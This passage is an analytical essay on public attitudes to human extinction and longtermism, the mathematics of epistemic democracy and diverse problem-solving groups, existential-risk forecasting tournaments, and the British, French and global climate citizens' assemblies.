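Parfit thought extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe that kills almost everyone, but he guessed that most people would disagree. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this on 1,251 British participants. One group compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Schubert and colleagues used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes from best to worst in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

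Someone who counts only deaths would choose the first step, which kills four times as many people as the second, but someone who cares more about the loss of humanity's future would choose the second. Only 23% chose the second, so Parfit was right that most people would choose the first.

Other groups saw different versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another it made people sterile. A third group was reminded that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, and a fourth was told that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share who thought the step to extinction made the greater difference,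 among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

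Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility results support the first claim, though the sterility effect was not statistically significant in the American sample. The reminder supports the second, but it was one-sided, since it didn't mention that the future might go badly or that some philosophers see no loss in people never being born. The last version also described a future that few people expect. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average participant thought the future would be only about as good as the present.

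The last column is the best direct evidence of a gap between the field's supporters and the public. Schubert and colleagues recruited this group through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and the 86% is 24 of 28 people. They had already chosen existential risk as their top cause, so some of the gap is unsurprising. The question also didn't cover their reasons, so someone moved by Burke's idea of a partnership between generations could give the same answer as a total utilitarian.

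### Where preventing extinction ranks

Most people think extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. In each sample, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within about a century would be bad, fewer than 10% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither.

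In the 2022 sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when the 2024 sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The two samples were different people, but the wording probably explains most of the difference, because it is easy to call something the highest priority when you don't have to compare it with anything else.

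Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it deserved top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, well above the median participant's estimate of the actual risk. A strong longtermist would set the threshold far lower.

The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This cut their median threshold for human extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group, but it did not change how they ranked extinction against other issues. Another experiment gave people a 10–15 minute lesson in expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value. The lesson did not change their priorities either, though this method does not settle whether to count future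 lives.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, but the results from their own control groups give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour an ordinary issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the January 2023 control group averaged 0.54 and the March group averaged −0.68. Both groups were Americans recruited through the same website. The January group had just considered a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may have been enough to shift their answers towards preventing extinction.

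### Are more happy people better?

Total utilitarianism implies that a world improves whenever it gains a happy person. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, found that the American public is not neutral about creating happy people, though many philosophers find neutrality more intuitive. They asked 157 people to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and to rate the effect of adding one extremely happy person. The average rating was 5.1 on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (no difference) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.1, so participants thought the harm was about as large as the benefit.

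Participants' answers fit total utilitarianism less well as the numbers grew. In a second experiment, adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.6, while adding one to a world of ten billion scored 4.7. A total utilitarian would give both the same score. Caviola and colleagues then described happy civilisations that would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no overcrowding. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Their median ideal population was 1.5 million, compared with Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives. Some participants still mentioned overcrowding in their comments, so they may not have fully accepted the description.

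Participants also cared about how happy the average person was. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked them to compare 1,000 people at the highest possible level of happiness, 100, with a billion people at level 50, who have 500,000 times as much happiness in total. Participants asked for a gut reaction leaned towards the smaller population, averaging 2.9 on a scale where 4 meant the two were equally good. Those told to think hard averaged 3.6, which was closer to the total view but still favoured the smaller population. Participants favoured 100,000 people at level 90 over the 1,000, so they were willing to give up a little average happiness for a much larger population.

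Participants also did not weigh happiness and suffering equally in every experiment. When both were mild and equally intense, they said on average that 62% of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than no world at all. The most common answer, however, was 51%, which fits the total utilitarian view that anything over half is enough.

In The Unjournal's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, reviewer Stijn Bruers expressed weak confidence in the finding that people reject neutrality. Bruers expected the answer to depend on which populations people could choose between. The fall from 5.6 to 4.7 shows that context matters, though both scores were above the neutral point.

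### Duties to future generations

Concern for future generations is mainstream. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility to future generations*, analysed survey responses from 109,513 people in 34 European countries, collected from 2009 to 2011, on whether their country needed reforms to benefit future generations "even if that means making some sacrifices now". A majority agreed in every country except Latvia (48%), and in most countries more than 70% did. Political ideology, age and gender made almost no difference. But the question did not specify the size of the sacrifice or how far ahead to look, and so soon after the financial crisis, many people may have been thinking of pensions and public debt.

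Americans seem to underestimate how common concern for future generations is, which could make an ordinary view look like a niche one. *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026) reports two surveys on the question. According to Good Good Good's *New study*, the 1,000 respondents cared substantially about future generations but underestimated how much other Americans cared.

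Researchers who measure public support for longtermism often use a questionnaire called the Longtermism Beliefs Scale. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, which used the scale, describes longtermism as concern for future generations, a belief that humanity has vast potential if it reduces extinction risks, and a belief that people today can help create a good future. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) write that longtermist ideals "have a foothold in the general population". That may well be true of these ideals, but people can hold all of them without being strong longtermists if they still think curing the sick comes first.

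Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing moral theories in *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, a survey of 3,619 people in three rich countries (the United States, France and Japan) and four emerging economies (China, India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates). Participants rated twelve principles from 0 to 6. Keeping nature and society clean came first (5.21). The principle that humanity and civilisation should not cease to exist because of people's actions came third (5.06), and the principle that people today should maximise the total well-being of present and future generations came tenth (4.84).

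These differences are small, and respondents approved of all twelve principles, so the survey does not show that the public rejects utilitarianism. Respondents may also have understood "maximise" to mean making a fixed number of people happier rather than creating more people. Survival ranked from second in the United States and France to ninth in India. In the emerging economies, the online samples included too many young and urban people to represent the whole country.

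### Artificial intelligence

Few people seem to think of AI first when asked about extinction. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes an earlier study in which American and Dutch respondents listed, in their own words, three possible causes of extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports greater awareness in a later survey of 300 Americans, but calls the method rough and puts little weight on the exact figure. It describes awareness as clearly rising, but majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction as still unlikely.

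Extinction also appears to be a poor campaign message. In a test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test measured what might get people to act, not what they believe or which laws they would accept. People who want to slow AI down to protect their children would still be allies of those who want to prevent extinction.

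Hiromitsu and colleagues asked respondents which arguments they found persuasive for banning a technology, such as AI or nuclear technology, that would benefit people now but harm future generations. Of the respondents, 36% chose avoiding harm to future people, 33% chose the survival of humanity, and 24% chose maximising total well-being. Only 11% found none persuasive. A person can find an argument persuasive and still oppose the policy, so the other 89% would not necessarily vote for a ban. Across the survey's policy questions, many people who rejected every argument had rated the underlying principles highly, and their comments suggest that they objected to the proposed taxes and bans.

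### What the answers are worth

The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) says that views on extinction, including those of participants in the 2019 experiments, may be unusually unstable, partly because most people have hardly thought about the subject. Syropoulos (2025), in *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries*, similarly reports that brief psychological exercises can widen people's concern for future generations.

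In surveys conducted years apart in two very different countries, roughly two-thirds or more of people call extinction bad, so this is probably a real and stable opinion. But the share who consider it uniquely bad can more than triple after a few sentences about a wonderful future. A government could not claim a public mandate from either the lower or the higher figure. It would need to know what people think after hearing both sides and having time to discuss them, which is the purpose of a citizens' assembly.

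With that caution, the surveys support part of Cremer and Kemp's claim. The public shares one important premise of total utilitarianism, that additional happy lives can make the world better, but does not want ever-larger populations. It accepts duties to future generations, but not the priority that strong longtermism gives them. The studies largely did not test attitudes to transhumanism. The wonderful future in the 2019 experiment had peace and much greater happiness, but no radically longer lives or redesigned bodies. The studies also did not test whether people would see permanent technological stagnation as a catastrophe, though those who chose a happy civilisation of 1.5 million that stayed the same size for millions of years seem unlikely to.

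The views of existential-risk researchers are less certain. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas say in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) that research on AI alignment reflects mainly utilitarian values, but they give no survey of the researchers and warn against dividing people concerned about AI into two camps. The 71 supporters in the 2019 study differed sharply from the public over extinction. Finding out whether existential-risk researchers differ as much from the public over population size or human enhancement would require asking them the same questions.

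## Do diverse groups judge catastrophic risks better than experts?

Citizens may have a right to decide which dangers they live with even if they often judge those dangers badly, but Cremer and Kemp also claim that citizens would judge them well. They argue that democratic procedures have the best chance of finding the right path into the long-term future, if there is one, and that more diversity would also make research on extinction more accurate. This is a form of epistemic democracy, the view that democracy is justified partly by its tendency to reach correct answers. The evidence for it comes from mathematics, computer simulations and, more recently, the record of people who tried to forecast catastrophes.

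### Votes and averages

The oldest of the mathematical arguments is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It covers a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right and that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a group of three has a correct majority 64.8% of the time. All three are right in 21.6% of cases (0.6³) and exactly two in 43.2% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

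The same arithmetic can make a group less accurate than its members. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. The theorem therefore can't show that a large group would judge an unfamiliar technology well, because it assumes that the members are more likely to be right than wrong.

It also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. Suppose the evidence is misleading one time in five, and each voter is right 65% of the time when the evidence is good but only 40% of the time when it is misleading. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of 101 is now right only about 80% of the time. A million voters would do no better, since they would all have the same bad evidence.

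Estimates follow a different rule, which Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 60, and the truth is 25. Their average guess is 30, so the group's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, which average 491.7. The variance, which measures how spread out the guesses are around their average, is 466.7. The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance (491.7 − 466.7 = 25).

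This is true of any set of numbers, so the group's squared error can never be larger than its members' average squared error. The group may still do no better than its best member. Here, the person who guessed 20 was also off by 5. More disagreement doesn't always help either. If the third person had guessed 100, the variance would have risen to 1,622, but the group's average would have been 43.3, much further from the truth.

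In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) explains why voters' mistakes might cancel out. One voter may judge a presidential candidate on social policy and another on the economy, so where one goes wrong the other is more likely to be right. She accepts that majority rule would amplify a prejudice most voters shared, but thinks the worst cases are unlikely if voters are minimally informed and live in a society that encourages dissent. This hope is reasonable for elections, which happen every few years and concern matters voters know something about, but less reasonable for dangers that nobody has experienced.

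### Hong and Page's problem solvers

Cremer and Kemp rely mainly on a model of problem solving from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In the model, a team chosen at random from a varied pool can beat a team of the pool's best performers. The possible solutions are 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value. A problem solver is a routine with three step lengths, such as 3, 8 and 2. From point 100, it checks point 103 and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries a step of 8, then 2, then 3 again, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value.

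With step lengths from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 possible solvers. The experimenter runs each solver from all 2,000 starting points and ranks the solvers by the average value they reach. The best form one group and a random selection forms another. Within each group, members take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can find a better point.

Grim, Singer and colleagues rebuilt the model in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, with nine solvers in each group and values from 1 to 100. The random groups averaged 94.82 and the groups of top performers averaged 92.53. The random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The top performers lost because they were too similar. On one ring, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve possible lengths, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

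Hong and Page also published a theorem to explain such results. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates it with an example that has four possible answers and three solvers. The table shows which answer each solver reaches from each starting point.

| Starting answer and its value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.25) | B | A | B |
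| B (0.5) | B | C | B |
| C (0.75) | D | C | C |
| D (1) | D | D | D |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but it cannot improve on B. Solver 2 can turn B into C, and solver 1 can then turn C into D. Together, the three solvers reach D from every starting point and score 1, while any number of copies of solver 1 would still score 0.75.

### Thompson's objection

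The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks Hong and Page's theorem does little more than repeat its assumptions (*Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, 2014). They assume that every solver sometimes fails, that no solver ever makes an answer worse, and that whenever the group has not found the best answer, someone can change it. It follows almost at once that everyone together will beat any one solver. Thompson also found that the published version was false, because it omitted the assumption that no two answers are equally good. Without that assumption, solvers can go back and forth between two equally good answers and never reach the best one.

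The theorem also depends on allowing copies of the same solver. Thompson explains this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that contains all six solvers, while the best fifty from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be copies of the same solver. The first group wins because it includes the best solver and the other five. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and fifty able people would not work like copies anyway. Thompson says that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, whereas ten people would probably divide up the work.

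Romaniega agrees with Thompson and adds that in his example, a group without solver 1 could not outperform solver 1. This is wrong by his own measure. Solvers 2 and 3 together always reach at least C and average 0.8125, so two weaker solvers beat the best one. The example therefore shows that complementary skills can matter more than individual scores. But it gives no reason to think that a random group of citizens would have complementary skills for a particular problem.

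Thompson also objected to the computer experiment. She reproduced Hong and Page's result but argued that random selection explained it better than diversity, since computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve a search. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing the step lengths of two solvers position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity on this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

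In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues found instead that the most diverse groups did better than random ones under roughly the original conditions. The results probably differ because the two tests measured diversity differently. On Hong and Page's measure, a solver with steps 1, 2, 3 and another with steps 3, 1, 2 are as different as possible, although they use the same steps. Holman and colleagues repeated step lengths as little as possible, so their groups could search more of the ring. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, similarly conclude that the range of steps accounts for most of the benefit and their order for little. Thompson was right that the theorem proves very little, but having a wider range of steps in a group does seem to produce the result in the simulation.

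### Are the best performers experts?

The top performers in the original model were mostly lucky, not experts in the ordinary sense. The values on the ring are random, so knowing where one good answer is doesn't help a solver find another, and there is nothing for an expert to learn. Holman and colleagues divided the ring in two and found that a solver's score on one half explained only 1% of the variation in scores on the other.

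Holman and colleagues then made the problem more orderly by giving random values to only some of the points and filling the gaps with gradually changing values, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. Solvers that did well on one problem now did well on similar ones, as real experts should. With a little smoothing, performance on one half explained about 60% of the variation in performance on the other, and with slightly more it explained at least 85%. The random groups kept their advantage at first, but the best performers overtook them on still smoother rings.

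The advantage returned when the solvers had more step lengths to choose from, or when all members proposed solutions at once and the group adopted the best one. Mixed groups often did best under these more realistic conditions. Adding one expert to a random group made it at least as good as an entirely random one at every level of smoothness, and adding one or two random members often improved groups of experts.

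*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that they provide no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Experiments with people and animals suggest that whether it does depends on the task. According to a review of these experiments, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more when a group has to estimate a quantity, and ability usually matters more in difficult technical or mathematical problems. Work on catastrophic risk includes both kinds of task.

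Hankins and colleagues still defend a qualified form of Hong and Page's conclusion. When they added misunderstandings between team members to the model, diverse teams still tended to do better, though how much better depended on the problem and on how the team worked together. They also stress that the model assumes everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better as soon as they see both. This assumption is especially important for Cremer and Kemp's argument because existential-risk researchers disagree about whether a world without further technological progress would be a catastrophe, so they have no agreed ranking of solutions on that subject.

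### From problem solvers to citizens

Landemore sees democracy as combining two tasks. Citizens or their representatives first discuss a problem and look for solutions, which she compares to Hong and Page's model, and then they vote, which she compares to averaging predictions. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's doubts start a discussion that leads a jury nearly certain of guilt to acquit. None of the jurors could have confidently reached that verdict alone, but each noticed something the others had missed.

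Landemore infers that, other things being equal, including more people makes a group wiser because it brings in more ways of thinking. Her *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2013) uses this argument to support choosing representatives by lot. Holman and colleagues report that she prefers this to hand-picking people with unusual skills because she thinks political questions are too unpredictable for anyone to know beforehand which skills will be needed.

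This is a good argument for not letting one profession draw up every plan. A nurse or a bus driver might see at once why an evacuation would fail, even if they knew nothing about volcanoes. The argument is much weaker when the question is how far volcanic ash would spread, because most people have no way to work that out. The model leaves out people without a workable method, since even the weakest solver in the model can always recognise a better answer and never makes one worse. Romaniega points out that the theorem's assumptions also imply that a large enough random group would always find the right answer and agree on it unanimously, which no parliament or jury system does.

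Discussing a question before voting on it can also undermine the vote, because the jury theorem requires independent judgements and people who have spent a weekend persuading one another no longer have them. The discussion may still be worthwhile if it makes each person more accurate, but a unanimous vote afterwards is weaker evidence than the same vote from people who had never met.

Cremer and Kemp use Hong and Page's simulations to support two reforms, a more varied research field and democratic judgement of its policies. The simulations give some support to a more varied field, particularly where mixed groups outperform groups of specialists. They give very little support to democratic judgement, because they do not compare citizens with experts. Supporters of that reform have to rely more on the argument that people should control the risks imposed on them.

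### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions on many subjects. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally considered another team's arguments.

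The institute's full report defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The table gives each group's median estimates of the chances of three outcomes by 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of debate barely changed these differences, and the two groups remained furthest apart on AI. The participants were well informed and were rewarded for persuading each other, so this result is discouraging for anyone who expects deliberation to produce agreement. In the Hong–Page model, a solver who sees a better answer always adopts it. The forecasters saw one another's answers but mostly kept their own, because they had no way to tell which was better.

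The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could score by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant subject were almost equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile.

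This counts against the idea that untrained people are as good as specialists at forecasting on these subjects. The public sample did not take part in the tournament's discussions, so this is not a test of a citizens' assembly. It also compares individuals, while epistemic democrats make a claim about groups. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining judgements helped a good deal even among already skilled people.

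Neither the experts nor the superforecasters could individually beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median forecast may have done slightly better than the first rule but did not beat the second. Grim and colleagues mention similar findings by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political experts' predictions for decades and found little evidence that the experts beat amateurs or simple formulas. The simple rules were hard to beat in the tournament because many of its questions concerned rare events that did not happen or trends that continued, but these rules would be useless for predicting a sudden catastrophe.

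### Errors that everyone shares

The largest mistakes in the tournament were common to both groups. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on four measures of AI progress, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

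Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Averaging the two predictions gives $4, which is further from the actual cost than the superforecasters' figure. Adding a second group with different training made the estimate worse because both groups had predicted too low a cost. On AI, the experts came closer, so nobody could have known in advance which group to follow on every subject.

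A later panel shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. In estimates the institute published in 2025, biology and biosecurity experts gave a median annual chance of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem solving. Most experts did not expect that before 2030, but a model had already done it by April 2025. The experts could correct this mistake because someone had run the test, but they had no comparable way to check the 1.5% estimate.

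### Risks that happen once

Extinction forecasts are much harder to test than daily rain forecasts, which can soon be checked against the weather. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to record the result, and survival is only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and 6%, and you consider them equally credible. The first gives survival a probability of 99% and the second 94%, so if humanity survives, you should raise your confidence in the first forecaster from 50% to only about 51%.

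So far, short-term accuracy has not helped to identify who judges long-term risk better. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions and their estimates of long-term risk. More questions can be scored in 2030, but most of those will also be about steps towards a catastrophe, such as progress in AI, rather than catastrophes themselves.

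Diverse groups are most useful when part of a problem can be checked. Engineers can test whether backup generators start, and a team of engineers, nurses and farmers will probably think of more ways for a food supply to fail than a team of philosophers. Estimates of the probability of extinction can't be tested this way, but averaging several is still sensible because it limits the effect of one person's eccentric view. Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone has picked up from the same few books or researchers.

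An assembly of a hundred citizens who all hear the same four witnesses also has far fewer than a hundred independent opinions on how likely a disaster is, so the accuracy of its estimate depends heavily on who chose the witnesses.

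## Citizens' assemblies and other participatory methods in practice

The largest trials of citizens' assemblies on a global danger have been about climate change. Cremer and Kemp cite such experiments as evidence that people often become more concerned, and more willing to act, after studying a danger together. They note that climate assemblies have recommended laws against ecocide, the mass destruction of nature, and changes across whole sectors of the economy. In these trials, the organisers also decided a great deal before any member voted.

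### The British climate assembly, step by step

In June 2019 the United Kingdom passed a law committing it to net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Six committees of the House of Commons then commissioned an assembly on how to meet the target. Because the target was already set, the assembly could compare routes to net zero but could not show whether informed citizens would have chosen that goal. *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that Parliament also gave the organisers a list of topics to prioritise and others to leave aside. Asking an assembly how to build advanced AI safely would similarly exclude the option of a moratorium.

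The organisers of Climate Assembly UK chose its members by lot. According to the assembly's own report, *The path to net zero*, one in five of the 30,000 invitations went to addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. The invitations brought 1,748 positive responses (5.8%). A computer then picked 110 of these people at random within quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, town or country, and concern about climate change. Of the 110, 108 attended the assembly's first weekend, in January 2020.

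Quotas can make a group resemble the country on seven measures, but about 94% of the invitation letters produced no volunteer. People who will give up several weekends to discuss policy may differ from their neighbours in ways that no quota covers. The quota for climate concern partly addressed this. About 18% of members were "not very" or "not at all" concerned about climate change, compared with 14% of the public. However, Elstub and colleagues found that members' concern rose between the recruitment survey and the first weekend. The invitation had named the subject, which gave people time to read about it. The evaluators recommend telling recruits as little as possible about the topic, though people invited to an assembly on human extinction might reasonably want to know the subject before committing a month of weekends to it.

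The assembly's funders contributed £560,000, or about £5,200 per member. Members received £150 a weekend, plus travel, accommodation and childcare where they needed it. If every member was paid for all six weekends, the fees came to about £97,000, roughly a sixth of the total funding. Parliament provided only £120,000, and two charitable foundations gave £220,000 each. The foundations had no say in the programme, but one was the European Climate Foundation, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether a more neutral funder was available.

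Four "expert leads" drafted the programme, suggested speakers and wrote each speaker's brief. A panel of 19 people from organisations as different as Greenpeace and the free-market Adam Smith Institute commented on the plans, and parliamentary officials gave final approval. The 47 speakers were either "informants", who had to cover the range of evidence and opinion, or "advocates", who argued for their own position. Members knew in advance which were which. Afterwards, 78% of members agreed that the information had been fair and balanced, 6% disagreed and the rest were unsure. This is a good result, but members would have had trouble noticing any argument that the speakers left out.

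Assembly members discussed the evidence at tables of seven or eight, each with a professional facilitator. The organisers changed the seating regularly and separated the loudest members. Elstub and colleagues judged most of the discussion to be very good, and found that members gave reasons that appealed mainly to the common good. The quality improved when the pandemic forced the later weekends online, so future assemblies could save money by meeting partly online.

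Members drafted some of the proposals themselves and voted on others that the expert leads had prepared. Most votes were secret. To fit everything in, the organisers split the assembly into three groups, so only about 36 people voted on how the country should travel. Even a random sample of 36 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so a narrow vote is nearly meaningless as a measure of what an informed public would want. Elstub and colleagues thought the split was a mistake and that the planned four weekends were too few for the subject.

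### What members wanted and what Parliament did

According to LSE, the members supported measures that would cost people money or change their habits, including a levy on frequent fliers and lower meat consumption. World Nuclear News' *UK Citizens' Assembly demands action on climate change* reports that 35% agreed nuclear power should be part of the plan, 46% disagreed and 18% were unsure. So the public wariness of nuclear power that Cremer and Kemp mention can persist even after several weekends of expert evidence.

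Climate Assembly UK reports that members drafted 41 extra recommendations on the last weekend and passed 39. They may have agreed with nearly all of them, or they may have been reluctant to vote down one another's ideas after five months together.

Several of the parliamentary committees opened inquiries that drew on the report. But the committees scrutinise policy rather than make it, and the Institute for Government stresses that Parliament, not the government, organised the assembly. Elstub and colleagues add that the report was very long, that the 2019 election had changed the committees' membership, and that the committees at first had no clear plan for using the results. Few members of the public heard of the assembly.

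The assembly's most direct route to influence was Chris Stark, who headed the government's climate advisers, the Committee on Climate Change. In The ICON's *UK's first Citizens' Climate Assembly publishes final report*, he promised to draw on the assembly's views, where possible, in the committee's next major advice to the government. Stark had also been one of the assembly's four expert leads. This probably made the recommendations more usable, but it meant that he both helped frame the options and interpreted the answers.

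### France's promise of "no filter"

President Emmanuel Macron announced a French climate convention in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests against policies that many people considered unfair. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had nine months to find ways of cutting emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The convention cost €6.7 million, or about €45,000 per member. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2020) comparison, its budget was nearly ten times the British assembly's, and it was presented as a political chamber itself, while the British assembly advised one.

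That status came from Macron's promise, described in Terra Nova's *Citizen's Climate Convention*, to send the most developed proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. Berghmans (2024) calls the mandate ambiguous because filters existed in practice, and adds that arguably they should have. The organisers also shaped the debate by dividing it into five themes, including housing, consumption and production. This left no obvious place for a policy that affected all five, such as a general carbon tax.

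The convention adopted 149 proposals. The most disputed was a cut in the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour, which 60% of members supported, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*. Macron rejected it and two others. He committed to the remaining 146, as IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France* reports.

Two later counts differ on how many he delivered. The table shows the figures from the consultancy Carbone 4, converted to percentages, beside those from *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025).

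| Fate of the proposals | Carbone 4 | Averchenkova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted as written | 12% | 20% |
| Adopted in part or in a changed form | 70% | 51% |
| Not adopted | 17% | 29% |

The 2025 study may have a higher figure for full adoption because it could include measures that took effect late. But it also has a higher figure for rejection, so the two counts must have used different standards for partial adoption. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. They also found that some of the proposals had not been part of the established political debate before the convention met.

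Having 71% of its proposals adopted in some form would be a success for an ordinary advisory body, but Macron had promised much more, and the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Breaking that promise probably did more damage than making a modest one would have. Partial adoption could also be a bigger problem for some catastrophic risks than it was for household emissions. Insulating half a country's homes brings roughly half the benefit, but a ban on dangerous experiments may achieve very little if it exempts one careless laboratory.

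### One hundred people for the whole world

Most catastrophic risks cross borders, and Cremer and Kemp suggest that citizens from around the world could deliberate about the futures they prefer. In 2021, a group of civil society organisations attempted something like this with the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis. They drew 100 points on the globe by lottery, using a NASA database of population density, and asked community organisations near each point to recruit someone (Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes the procedure). With 100 seats for 7.9 billion people, each member represented 79 million, so a country the size of Britain or France would on average get less than one seat.

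The Global Assembly's members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. Some of them read the resulting declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow on 1 November 2021. According to Bürgerrat's *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021), the declaration called on governments and people everywhere to cut emissions drastically and limit warming to 1.5°C.

Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, evaluated the assembly using surveys, transcripts and 48 interviews. They found that members from very different backgrounds expressed a fairly narrow range of views. Hardly anyone challenged economic growth under capitalism or doubted that climate change was real. Curato and colleagues suggest that one reason was the experts' influence on the terms of the debate. Members had little chance to question the testimony because much of it was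 pre-recorded. Many members saw the facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates.

This is a problem for Cremer and Kemp, whose argument depends on people thinking differently, because a lottery of places on a map does not guarantee that. Members also faced practical difficulties, including translators of uneven quality, lost internet connections and a lack of electricity. These criticisms are more convincing because Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees and was sympathetic to the project. She and her colleagues still regard the assembly as an important first attempt.

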